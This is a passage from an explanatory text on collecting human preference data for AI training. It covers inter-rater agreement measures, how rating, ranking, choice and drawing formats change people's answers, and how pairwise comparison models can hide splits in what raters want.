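Here m is the number of raters and n is the number of items. Each item's total is the sum of the ranks it received, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If two people rank three summaries in the order A, B, C and a third ranks them A, C, B, the totals are 3, 7 and 8, with an average of 6. S is then 9 + 1 + 4, or 14, and W is 168/216, or 0.78.

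A W of zero doesn't represent chance agreement. Random rankings give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.20 for five raters and 0.50 for two. W can also be converted into the average *Spearman correlation* between two raters, which compares the order of their items and is 0 on average for random rankings:

average correlation = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

For the three people above, this gives 0.67. Rankings made from ratings on a five-point scale contain many ties, which lower W unless the software corrects for them.

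### Drawings

For boxes and painted areas, the standard measure is *overlap*, also called intersection over union or the Jaccard index:

overlap = shared area / combined area

Suppose two people draw squares of the same size, but one is half a width further to the right. If each square has an area of 1, they share 0.5 and together cover 1.5, so the overlap is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. A related measure, *Dice*, divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas and gives 0.50 for the same squares, so a report should state which measure it uses.

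A small shift in position lowers overlap more for small shapes than for large ones. If two people draw the box for the council vote 240 pixels high, but one puts it 40 pixels lower, the overlap is 0.71. The same shift in a caption 60 pixels high gives 0.20, though both people may have wanted the caption under the photograph. Overlap also overstates agreement on large shapes. Two boxes that each cover 80% of a page must overlap by at least 0.60, wherever people put them. The overlap between drawings that people made for unrelated pages can serve as a baseline.

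The measure also works for words. To see which words raters read, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred two chatbot replies and had raters uncover the text with the mouse. The overlap between the words two raters concentrated on was 0.16 when they chose the same reply and 0.13 when they didn't, a difference too small to be clearly significant.

The table suggests a measure for each format.

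| What people provided | Measure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Choices, two raters | Cohen's kappa | Labels follow the output, not its position |
| Choices, three or more raters | Fleiss' kappa | Every item has the same number of raters |
| Choices with ties or missing answers | Krippendorff's alpha | The report states the distance function |
| Ratings | Intraclass correlation | Whether it describes one rater or an average |
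| Rankings of the same items | Kendall's W | The chance level for that number of raters |
| Open-ended descriptions | Kappa for each code | Weak codes aren't concealed by pooling |
| Boxes or painted areas | Overlap | Size of the shapes, and a baseline |
| Curves over time | Spearman correlation | It ignores how high people drew the curve |

All of these measures need a confidence interval. A simple method is to draw items at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. The developer recalculates the measure, repeats the process about 2,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. For the 5,651 pairs of research reports, the interval for kappa ran from 0.412 to 0.444. Broukhim and colleagues had 200 replies, and their interval for one listener ran from 0.229 to 0.378.

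### Do comparisons produce more agreement than ratings?

People often recommend comparisons because raters agree on them more than on ratings. The best recent test uses PPAINT, a dataset of 150 Chinese paintings that Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of painting, each rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on those qualities, answering "A wins", "tie" or "B wins".

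| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All five experts gave the same answer, in each format's own terms | 42.4% of pairs | 5.7% of paintings |
| All five agreed, after converting ratings to A/tie/B | 42.4% of pairs | 28.7% of pairs |
| Fleiss' kappa on the same pairs | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Kendall's W | 0.795 | 0.697 |

The first row, where comparisons look seven times better, isn't a fair test. Five people guessing at random would all agree 1.2% of the time with three possible answers and 0.16% of the time with five. People can also agree more easily that a masterpiece beats a weak painting than that it deserves exactly a 4.

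Zhao and colleagues therefore used each expert's ratings to work out which painting would win each of the 612 pairs, so that a painting rated 4 beat one rated 3. This reduced the gap in unanimity from 36.7 percentage points to 13.7, so nearly two-thirds of the apparent advantage of comparisons came from the form of the answers. The rest is more likely to reflect a real difference. Fleiss' kappa was higher for comparisons in 12 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

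The figures for Kendall's W are harder to interpret. The formula above converts them into average correlations of 0.74 and 0.62, which closely match those Zhao and colleagues report. But each expert's ranking from comparisons used 612 judgments for each quality, while the ranking from ratings used only 50 scores. More judgments help average out an expert's random errors, so the larger number of judgments probably explains part of the difference.

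The comparisons took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about 7, so a developer with a fixed budget could pay for many more raters if they only gave ratings. One expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons, while three experts' ratings correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. These correlations aren't strictly comparable, because three experts make up more of the five-expert panel than one does, but the three experts would have needed about an hour and a half in total and the one expert about seven hours.

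The experts also had advantages that ordinary raters might lack. They had seen examples of each score before they started, which should have made their ratings more consistent, and they already knew the paintings when they compared them. People who judge chatbot replies may not show the same gap.

### Agreement by task

Agreement also varies with what people judge. For the helpfulness choices in the table below, de Langis and colleagues recruited 300 people online, and three of them judged each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies. The figure for emotional conversations comes from *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026). Three annotators read seven conversations and predicted how the person in each had answered yes-or-no questions about what they wanted from the chatbot.

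| Task | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply is more helpful? | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.25 | de Langis and colleagues |
| How good is this written reply? | ICC, one rater | 0.24 (0.74 for about nine) | Broukhim and colleagues |
| How good is this spoken reply? | ICC, one rater | 0.31 (0.81 for about nine) | Broukhim and colleagues |
| Which painting is better? | Fleiss' kappa | 0.37 | Zhao and colleagues |
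| Which research report is better? | Fleiss' kappa | 0.43 | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* |
| What did this person want from an emotional conversation? | Cohen's kappa | 0.38 to 0.51 | Lubrano and colleagues |
| How relevant is this document to a search? | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.57 | Schmidt and colleagues |

The rows use different measures, so small differences between them mean little. The result for emotional conversations is especially uncertain because the sample was very small, and those annotators were guessing what someone else wanted rather than giving their own view.

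Raters agreed more on document relevance than on helpfulness. Schmidt and colleagues gave their annotators a more definite standard by asking four questions about each document, such as whether it was on topic and whether it was useful. Every annotator had a degree in the subject. A panel of at least three annotators reached an ICC of 0.80, while reaching that level for spoken replies took about nine people. The study differs from the others in several ways, so it doesn't show whether the questions, the annotators' expertise or the task itself raised agreement.

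Comparing topics within one study avoids most of these problems. For the research reports, kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. People seem to agree more on topics where they can check whether a report is right.

Older studies mostly reported agreement as a percentage. Broukhim and colleagues list 73–77% for text summaries in 2020, 63% for helpful and harmless replies in 2022 and 60% for music in 2024. These figures are mainly of historical interest, because the models and instructions have changed. If the choices were evenly split, the percentages correspond to kappas of about 0.46 to 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20. The kappa of 0.26 is close to the alpha of 0.25 that de Langis and colleagues found when they collected new judgments on pairs from the same 2022 dataset. Their raters matched the original labels 59% of the time.

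A trained model can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, though some researchers treat human agreement as a limit on how well a model can do. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, for example, calls the experts' 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound for any model trained on their choices. Suppose 83% of experts prefer the same report in every pair. Two experts picked at random will agree about 72% of the time, but a model that always chooses the favourite will match the majority every time and a random expert 83% of the time.

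### What low agreement can mean

Researchers usually call a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". James points out that not all researchers accept these cut-offs, which also can't show why people disagreed. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) summarises earlier research that traces disagreement to ambiguous material, different interpretations and different values, as well as to mistakes, so the remedy depends on the cause.

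If raters make errors, the developer needs better instructions, more time per item or different raters. Errors usually come from particular people, who also fail attention checks or answer implausibly fast. People with no real preference can cause similar disagreement without doing anything wrong. One PRISM participant, for example, gave the same greeting three different scores. Asking the same question again later can help identify these cases.

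When raters disagree because a question is unclear, the question needs rewriting. If one rater chooses a summary because it is accurate and another rejects it because it is dull, they may agree that it is both accurate and dull, and differ only about what "better" means. Their written reasons should show this. The developer can then ask about accuracy and liveliness separately and check whether raters agree more on each.

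Raters can understand the question and still disagree because they want different things. Suppose five people always choose the shorter summary and five always choose the longer one. All ten answer carefully, but only 20 of the 45 possible pairs of raters agree, and Fleiss' kappa is −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Better instructions wouldn't raise agreement unless they told raters to ignore their own preferences. To detect this kind of disagreement, the developer can check whether people who disagree on one pair of summaries also disagree on similar pairs. Random errors wouldn't produce that pattern. Taking a majority vote would discard it, and it is the most useful information in the data.

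De Langis and colleagues found that raters who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two replies. They also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315 for raters who agreed. The researchers interpret this as indecision. A disagreement between two people who hesitated may therefore mean less than one between two people who chose quickly and can explain why, although the study didn't test this directly.

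### What high agreement can't show

Agreement measures whether people gave the same answer, not whether that answer captured what they want. If ten people all want a 60-word summary and the candidates have 120 and 200 words, all ten may pick the shorter one. Kappa would then be 1, even though neither summary is the length they wanted.

Developers can also produce agreement through the way they run a project. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers, so those selected were bound to agree more with one another. James warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can raise agreement, and that tight deadlines may too, by encouraging superficial judgments. Raters' shared habits also raise agreement. Broukhim and colleagues found that longer replies tended to get higher ratings, especially in writing. If all raters use length as a shortcut, they will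 agree more, whether or not the longer reply is better.

The same study shows how much two fairly reliable sets of ratings can differ. When the researchers averaged the ratings for each reply, readers and listeners preferred the same reply on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give. Some of this must be noise, since many pairs were close. But in a statistical model, hearing the replies also changed people's preferences more on some prompts than on others. The preferred reply changed on 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of the rest. Someone designing a voice assistant could therefore collect nine written ratings per reply, get a respectable ICC and still train the assistant to give replies that listeners like less.

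A more direct test is to compare raters' answers with those of the person whose preference matters. In the pilot by Lubrano and colleagues, the three annotators also predicted which of several replies each participant had preferred. The best annotator was right 72% of the time and the worst 50%, no better than guessing. However, the annotators' agreement with one another on the yes-or-no questions would count as roughly moderate.

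## Whether people give different answers in different formats

People's answers often change with the format, even though a preference for a sixty-word summary, for example, shouldn't depend on how a developer asks about it. It's hard to say how often the format causes the change, because people also contradict themselves and one another when the format stays the same, and few studies separate this inconsistency from the effect of the format.

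The ideal test would use one task, such as designing the council summary, and have people describe what they want, draw it and choose between finished examples. It isn't clear that anyone has run this test. The nearest studies compare only some of these formats, and several concern what people see or believe rather than what they want.

### Writing, ranking and rating

Stokes, Lin and Bearfield (2025), in *Write, Rank, or Rate*, compared four ways of finding out what people take away from a chart. The charts showed a company's revenue over time as a line chart, a dot plot or a heatmap, which uses colour to show how high each value is. In a preliminary study, 62 people wrote down what they noticed, and the researchers grouped the answers into five types:

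- a trend across the whole chart
- a change over part of the chart, such as a fall between years 15 and 23
- a shape or pattern, such as "Every few years, revenue drops more and more"
- a single point, such as the highest value
- a cluster of similar values

The researchers then tried each format on a different group of people.

| What people did | People | Which takeaway came top | How shape did |
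|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote their main takeaway from one chart | 716 | Change over part of the chart | Least common |
| Ranked three charts by how well they showed a given takeaway | 233 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Ranked five takeaways for one chart | 231 | Shape | Top |
| Rated how much one takeaway stood out in one chart | 172 | Change over part of the chart | Significantly below the top |

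Shape was the least common takeaway when people wrote their own, but it ranked highest when they put five takeaways in order. Someone who used only one of these formats would think that people notice shape most or hardly at all, depending on the format.

Stokes and colleagues suggest that shape is hard to put into words but stands out when people can compare it with other takeaways. The ratings support the role of comparison. Like the ranking group, the rating group read ready-made takeaways, but they saw them one at a time and scored shape lower than changes over part of the chart. Supplying the words therefore wasn't enough to give shape the highest score. However, the ranking group judged how well the chart showed each takeaway, while the rating group judged how much each one stood out, and this difference in wording may also have affected the results.

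There are other reasons not to read too much into the contrast. The researchers counted how many people wrote each type of takeaway, but for the rankings they looked mainly at the whole order. If everyone ranked a takeaway second but nobody thought of it first, it would rank very well overall but never appear in the written answers. Shape's lead was also uncertain for some charts. For line charts, shape wasn't significantly ahead of changes over part of the chart (p = 0.075), and for dot plots it was significantly ahead only of single points.

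When people ranked charts, they put the line chart first 58% of the time and the heatmap last 76% of the time, largely regardless of the takeaway. They also said they were much more familiar with line charts (4.7 out of 5) than with heatmaps (1.8). They may have favoured what they knew, or line charts may be better at showing change over time. The written answers were more varied, with heatmaps prompting more remarks about clusters and line charts more about short-term changes. The ratings showed no significant differences of this kind.

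The written answers also took the most work to analyze. Two researchers independently coded 60% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. Some answers were ambiguous. "Revenue peaked in Year 5", for example, could refer to one point or to the years around it. The researchers had also asked which years each person had in mind, which often settled such cases.

The study has two important limits for anyone collecting preferences. People can notice something in a chart without caring about it, so their takeaways don't necessarily show what they want. Each group also used only one format, so the study shows that the groups' answers differed, but not how many individuals would have changed their answer in another format.

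#### Asking a language model instead

Stokes and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4o. Its answers changed with the format too, but differently from people's. It mostly wrote about single points, ranked overall trends highest, and gave its highest ratings to changes over part of the chart. Only the ratings came close to people's. Of its written takeaways, 63% were accurate, compared with 97% of people's. Newer models probably read charts better, but a developer who wants to know how a format affects people should still test it on people.

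### Ratings and choices for chatbot replies

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings with pairwise choices in a setting much closer to AI training, using 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model of the time. Thirteen annotators rated each reply separately from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the replies in pairs and chose one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's answers in each format and turned the ratings into choices, so that a reply rated 5 beat a reply rated 4.

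The results differed on 59.4% of the pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for an AI judge, but its tables have the two figures the other way round.) That sounds as though ratings and choices usually contradict each other. The full breakdown is less dramatic:

| Ratings and choices compared | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Equal in both formats | 13.3% |
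| Equal in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Only the last row contains true reversals. Most of the disagreement comes from ties, which made up 41% of results from the ratings and 31% from the choices. Two good replies can easily both get a 6, even if a person who saw them together would prefer one. If the researchers rounded the average ratings to whole numbers, as they did elsewhere in the paper, this would have created more ties.

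The agreement is still poor. Both formats produced a winner for 41.5% of the pairs, but they gave opposite winners in about a third of those, compared with the half expected from guessing. Cohen's kappa for the whole table is about 0.11.

Two groups of annotators would disagree to some extent even if they all used the same format. Bansal and colleagues measured this for choices by comparing one annotator's answer with the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. The same scoring gives 63.1% agreement between one group's ratings and another group's choices (40.6% full agreement plus half of the 45.0% where only one side said "equal"). Ratings therefore matched choices about as well as one annotator's choices matched those of other annotators.

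Combining three people's answers removes some of their random errors, so two groups of three should agree with each other more than a single person agrees with a group. They didn't, which suggests the format made some difference, though probably much less than 59.4% implies.

The researchers also collected a third set of answers, in which annotators saw two replies together and rated both from 1 to 7. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of pairs. Both sets of ratings used the same scale, so the scale can't explain the disagreement. People may look for different things when they see two replies at once, or the disagreement may again come mostly from inconsistency between annotators.

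When rating and choosing gave different winners, the two replies tended to have closer ratings than when the formats agreed, so many of these pairs were probably near-ties. In one case where annotators explained their answers, those who chose between the replies liked one for being dense and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the dense reply down, partly for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with raters rewarding dense replies and choosers caring more about accuracy. Too few annotators explained their answers to support either pattern well.

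A better study would have the same people answer in both formats, as the experts who judged Chinese paintings for PPAINT did. It would also repeat some questions in each format to measure how often people change their answers.

#### How the test format affects a model's measured improvement

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether a model trained on one kind of answer would score better in a test that used the same kind. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices. Both sets of training data came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, because human answers were too expensive to collect in that quantity. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 replies and each reward model picked the one it scored highest.

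People then compared the picked replies with those of an older OpenAI model, either by choosing between them or by rating each separately. The table shows how much using the picked replies raised Alpaca's win rate over taking one at random.

| Training data | Gain when people chose | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

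Training on choices looks about twice as good as training on ratings when the test uses choices, but the two look the same when the test uses ratings. The 0.7-point difference in the ratings test is too small to be meaningful, since a win rate based on 553 instructions is uncertain by up to about four points either way. Extra ties in the ratings don't seem to explain the pattern, because they should have shrunk the gains from both kinds of training, and only one shrank.

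The pattern also appeared with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and with a different training method, so it is less likely to be a fluke. A developer who trains and tests with choices alone may report an improvement that would look less than half as large if people had rated the replies. Testing in both formats costs more but would reveal the difference.

AI judges were no more consistent across formats than people. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and choices differed on 58% of about 42,000 pairs, again mostly because of ties, and GPT-4's differed on about half of a smaller set. Both models are now old, so developers need to check the judge they use more than they need these exact figures.

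### Why the format matters

#### Thinking of an answer or recognising one

A person answering an open question has to think of "put the vote first" herself, whereas a person choosing from a list only has to recognise it as something she'd like. Open questions can therefore miss things people care about, which may be why so few PRISM participants asked for privacy.

Survey researchers have long known that the format of a question can change people's answers. Around 1980, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some people an open question and gave others the same question with a list of answers. They found that an answer could be popular on the list even though few people volunteered it in response to the open question.

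A list can also suggest ideas that people didn't already have. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews ways of finding out what people think causes what, including asking about every possible connection and letting people draw a diagram. Asking about every connection may produce more accurate answers, because people have to consider connections they'd otherwise forget. But Ambuehl and colleagues warn that it may also point out connections that people would have ignored. This is a serious drawback if the aim is to learn how someone already thinks.

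Neither an open question nor a checklist shows exactly how many people want something. If 2% of people ask for privacy unprompted and 60% tick it on a list, the 2% leaves out people who forgot to mention it, and the 60% includes people who had never thought about it and saw no reason to say no. Making people choose between privacy and something else, such as a more personalised answer, would help to distinguish those who care about privacy from those who had no objection to it.

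#### What stands out

People who compare two things side by side notice the obvious differences first. Koesten, Dimmery and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Subjective visualization experiences* with simple bar charts about the weather. They varied whether the bars were vertical or horizontal, whether they were blue or grey, and whether the chart named its data source, which is the only one of the three that gives people a good reason to trust the chart.

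One group of 86 students rated charts one at a time. Naming a source raised their trustworthiness ratings by more than half a point on a five-point scale, while vertical bars added about a fifth of a point and blue slightly less. Another 127 students chose between two charts. They preferred vertical bars by 40 to 50 percentage points and blue by 20 to 30 points, while naming a source had a smaller effect on which chart they trusted.

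The sizes of these effects aren't directly comparable, because one set is in points on a scale and the other in percentages of choices. But the source had the largest of the effects when people rated charts for trustworthiness, and the smallest when they chose which of two charts to trust.

The source had a detectable effect on choices only when the two charts were otherwise identical, not when they also differed in colour or direction. Interviews with 20 more students help explain this. Some hadn't noticed the source, and one had noticed it but still trusted the other chart more because its vertical bars looked "more professional".

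Koesten and colleagues think that people who choose tend to compare one feature at a time, starting with the most important. They connect this with older work by the psychologist Amos Tversky and colleagues, who found that an option's most prominent feature counts for more when people choose than when they answer in other ways, such as *matching*, where a person fills in a missing value to make two options equally good. For example, a developer could ask the woman how short a summary would have to be to make up for putting the vote last.

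The same thing could easily happen with chatbot replies. Anyone can see that one reply is twice as long as the other, but finding a false date takes effort. A developer who wants to know how much people care about accuracy should show them pairs of replies that are alike in length and layout and differ only in accuracy.

In *What Catches the Eye?* (Das, Pelia and colleagues, 2026), 65 people chose between newspaper graphics about unemployment. Whether a graphic included a national average or a percentage scale accounted for 58.5% of the variation in their preferences, and colour accounted for 12.3%. Das and colleagues warn that forced choice may have inflated the 58.5% figure, because the average and the scale were the most visible difference between the graphics. They couldn't check this because they didn't collect ratings. Participants also wrote a reason for every choice, which might show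 whether they had considered other differences, but the researchers haven't analysed those reasons.

The low figure for colour also depends on which colours people saw. Das and colleagues compared red with blue and found almost no difference, but Koesten and colleagues compared blue with grey and found a clear one. The finding that colour accounts for 12% of preferences therefore applies only to red and blue on one newspaper page, and developers can't assume it holds for colour in general.

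#### What the question draws attention to

People also tend to give more weight to information that resembles the answer they have to give, as the Las Vegas gamblers did when they chose one bet but priced the other higher in chips. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic had already reported these *preference reversals* in the laboratory.

A reversal doesn't require anyone to change her mind about the options themselves. Suppose the woman compares two summaries and privately gives each one marks out of ten:

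| | Order | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Summary A: vote first, 150 words | 9 | 3 |
| Summary B: vote last, 60 words | 4 | 9 |

For example, a rater might consider summary A a 9 for order and a 3 for length, and summary B a 4 for order and a 9 for length. When she chooses between them, she gives order 70% of the weight and length 30%. A scores 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2 and B scores 5.5, so she picks A. Later the developer asks how many words she would cut from each summary before using it. This question makes her think more about length, so she gives order 40% of the weight and length 60%. A now scores 5.4 and B scores 7.0. If the developer assumes that fewer cuts mean a better summary, he will conclude that she prefers B.

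Psychologists use the term *procedure invariance* for the assumption that any reasonable way of asking people what they prefer will produce the same ranking of the options. Developers rely on this assumption whenever they turn ratings into comparisons or combine data from several formats.

Drawings can cause a similar problem when they follow rules that people don't know. In a formal diagram of causes, an arrow means one thing may affect another, and a missing arrow means it definitely doesn't. Ambuehl and colleagues doubt that most people realise this. Someone who leaves out an arrow may simply not have thought about it, just as a woman who leaves a photograph out of her page may not object to one.

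### Evidence that formats can agree

People sometimes give matching answers in different formats. In *How Do Viewers Synthesize Conflicting Information from Data Visualizations?*, Mantri, Subramonyam and colleagues (2022) showed 1,166 people two conflicting line charts, for instance about how public spending affects quality of life. Each person then gave an overall impression in several ways, by typing values for particular points, adjusting a line on an empty chart until it looked right, and choosing between two options.

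The researchers compared the decision implied by each person's line with the decision implied by their typed values. The two matched for 95–98% of people, depending on the experiment. This is some of the best evidence that drawing and typing can capture the same thing, because the same people did both.

This test is lenient, though, because with only two options, a steep line and a shallow one will often imply the same decision. When Mantri and colleagues compared the slopes themselves, the drawn and typed answers differed significantly in three to five of the twelve versions of each experiment, compared with about one expected by chance. People also gave the two answers within minutes of each other, so they may have remembered what they'd typed.

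People's typed values and drawn lines were consistent with each other, but their actual decisions matched both much less well, agreeing only 61–79% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%.

Other research found that people's drawings did not match their other answers. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Ambuehl and Huang had people watch three variables change over 100 rounds. Participants then gave numerical answers about how each variable affected the others and drew a diagram of the same relationships. The numerical answers predicted people's later choices well, but the diagrams predicted neither the choices nor the numerical answers.

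These two results may differ because of what people had to draw. A rising line on a chart has one obvious meaning, and anyone who can type the values can probably draw it, but most people have never learned the rules of arrow diagrams. If this explanation is right, drawings of a page layout should match descriptions of it fairly well, because both are about position, though this still needs testing.

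#### One mental picture, two tasks

Different answers can also come from the same underlying view. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*, tested this with computer-generated faces. Ten people did two tasks. In one, they saw two faces and chose the more familiar. In the other, they saw three and chose the odd one out. The method worked as follows:

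1. The researchers described each face with two numbers that summarised its shape, so that every face had a place on a flat map.
2. They assumed that each person had a private version of the map, on which some regions held faces that seemed likely to her and others held faces that seemed strange.
3. They wrote a separate rule for how someone would use her map in each task, allowing for mistakes.
4. They worked backwards from her answers to the map that best explained them, once for each task.

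Each person's two maps resembled each other more than they resembled other people's. The map from the familiarity task also predicted their odd-one-out answers as well as the map from the odd-one-out task did, but only with a separate rule for each task. Predictions were much worse under the assumption that people picked the most or least familiar face as the odd one out.

People might answer differently in two formats because they apply the same preferences differently in each. If so, a developer could combine the answers by modelling each format separately. Converting one kind of answer into the other, for example by treating ratings of 5 and 4 as a choice of the higher-rated item, would lose the information about how people use each format.

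When participants in the study were asked the same question again, they gave the same answer only 76% of the time in the familiarity task and 62% in the odd-one-out task. Participants who answered more consistently also had more similar maps (r = 0.69), which suggests that much of the remaining difference between the maps came from careless or uncertain answers. But the study had only ten participants, they judged faces rather than things they wanted, and both tasks were forced choices.

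Gronau, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Do Discrete Choice Experiments and Rating Scales Elicit the Same Preference Judgments?*, had the same people judge how strong colours were, both by rating them and by choosing between them. A model in which both kinds of answer came from one internal impression explained the results better than a model with a separate impression for each. Choices may have been the more sensitive measure.

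However, the colours differed in only one feature. Preference reversals happen when people shift weight from one feature to another, which they can't do when there is only one. Gronau and colleagues give a good reason to trust either format for a question such as "Which of these is shorter?", but not for one that requires a trade-off between length and detail.

People seem to have fairly stable impressions of individual features, and different formats can measure these impressions about equally well. People are less settled about how much each feature matters, and the format influences those judgments most. This difference may explain much of the conflict in the evidence.

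### Which answer to believe

When two formats produce different answers, the obvious test is which one better predicts what people do later. Koesten and colleagues mention a study of decisions on Swiss citizenship applications, in which choosing between two applicants in a survey matched real decisions better than assessing one applicant at a time. So forced choice isn't necessarily less accurate than other formats.

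The right format also depends on the situation the developer wants to predict. Someone picking one of four generated images compares them side by side, much as in a forced choice. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually sees a single reply, so she can't compare it with a livelier one, and she may care more about whether it answers the question. Separate ratings resemble her situation more closely, though they don't necessarily predict her satisfaction better.

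PRISM's participants both described the AI they wanted and scored chatbot replies, so a researcher could check whether their descriptions match their scores. A good place to start would be a trait that anyone can see, such as whether a reply sounds human. Some participants asked for this in their descriptions and others rejected it. If both groups gave similar scores to humanlike replies, then either the descriptions or the scores would be a poor guide to what these people want. Accuracy would be harder to test this way, because people who asked for factual answers might still give high scores to replies with errors they didn't notice.

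## Finding targets that comparisons hide

A length that few readers want can win every comparison. Suppose a developer is deciding how long the council summary should be. Of her readers, 40% want 100 words, 20% want 250 and 40% want 400. She writes three summaries that differ only in length and shows each reader two of them. Each reader picks the one closer to the length he wants.

| Pair | Who picks the first length | Share |
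|---|---|---|
| 250 or 100 | Readers who want 250 or 400 | 60% |
| 250 or 400 | Readers who want 250 or 100 | 60% |
| 100 or 400 | Readers who want 100, and half of those who want 250 | 50% |

A Bradley–Terry model fits these totals exactly. It gives 250 words a score of 0.41 and the other two lengths 0, because a lead of 0.41 predicts a 60% win rate and equal scores predict 50%. It therefore ranks 250 words first, although 80% of readers want a different length, and a developer who checks the model's fit will find nothing wrong.

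She would get the same totals if all her readers mildly preferred 250 and each picked it 60% of the time. If she can publish only one length, 250 may be a sensible compromise, since it misses a reader's target by 120 words on average, compared with 150 for either of the others. But if she can publish two, 100 and 400 would give 80% of readers exactly what they want, which she couldn't tell from the totals.

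Other splits among readers can be detected in comparison data. Suppose 60% of readers rank the lengths 100, 250, 400 from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Every pair then splits 60/40. In a Bradley–Terry model, a 60/40 split corresponds to a score gap of about 0.405. Gaps add up, so if 100 leads 250 by 0.405 and 250 leads 400 by the same amount, 100 leads 400 by 0.81. The model therefore predicts that 69% of readers prefer 100 to 400, but only 60% do.

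The developer could still miss the misfit, because a model fitted to all three pairs at once predicts about 57% for the neighbouring pairs and 63% for 100 against 400. None of these predictions is wrong by more than about three points. She would need roughly 300 answers per pair before the gap between 60% and 69% was twice its standard error. Even a clear misfit doesn't prove that readers are split. The totals would look the same if all readers thought 100 was best but made mistakes 40% of the time on every pair.

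### Questions that reveal a split

The simplest remedy is to ask each reader about more than one pair and record which answers came from the same reader. The table shows the results if every reader in the first example compares 250 with 100 and then 250 with 400.

| Answers to the two questions | Readers in the example | If everyone mildly preferred 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 100, then 250 | 40% | 24% |
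| 250 both times | 20% | 36% |
| 250, then 400 | 40% | 24% |
| 100, then 400 | 0% | 16% |

In both columns, 250 wins each question with 60%. Only the combinations differ, and a developer who discards the readers' identities can't see them.

Some large datasets have few answers from each person to link. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites LM Arena, a public site where people compare replies from two chatbots. Its January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

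A second remedy is to show all three lengths at once. Then 20% of readers choose 250 and 40% choose each of the others, whereas the scores from the paired comparisons predict 43% and 29%. This method works even if each person answers only one question, anonymously.

However, the developer has to keep the three-way answers as they are. If she turns each one into two pairs, with the chosen length beating each of the others, as Zhang and colleagues did with the four-way choices in their Community Alignment dataset, 250 wins only a third of the time in those pairs and a Bradley–Terry model ranks it last. The readers and their targets are the same, but 250 came first when they saw two lengths at a time and last when they saw three.

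#### Asking the same question twice

When there are only two options, the developer can ask people to compare them again later. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices on a single pair can't separate three explanations for an even split. People may firmly want different things, they may be choosing at random, or they may have wanted to answer "neither". Repeated questions identify the first of these:

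lasting disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers)

In the first example, two readers who compare 100 words with 400 disagree half the time. The 20% who want 250 words pick at random, and each of the others repeats the same answer every time, so a reader asked twice gives different answers 10% of the time on average. Lasting disagreement is 2 × (0.50 − 0.10), or 0.80. If every reader picked at random, both rates would be 50% and lasting disagreement would be 0.

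A developer who wants to separate all three explanations needs both the repeats and a button for "equal" or "neither", because only the button shows how many people would rather have given one of those answers.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated answers, and they assume that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first. But real people may remember what they picked. Someone who chose at random and repeats that choice a minute later will appear to have a firm preference, so the developer should leave a few days between the questions.

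### When a minority cares more

A choice also omits how much the person cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who is answering or which criterion they have in mind. It shows that when hidden context varies, ordinary preference learning ranks outputs by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an output wins against the alternatives. In the summary example, the Borda count is 60% for 250 words and 45% for each of the other lengths.

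One of their examples concerns students who want information about paying for college. A minority have low incomes and care a lot about Pell Grants, which the US government gives to students in financial need. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of students prefer an answer without the grant information by one point, and 30% prefer an answer with it by four points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group will pick the answer without grant information 73% of the time, and the second group will pick it 2% of the time. That answer wins 52% of comparisons overall, although the answer with grant information is half a point better on average.

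Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the difference by writing both measures in the same form:

value of an output = average over people of g(score)

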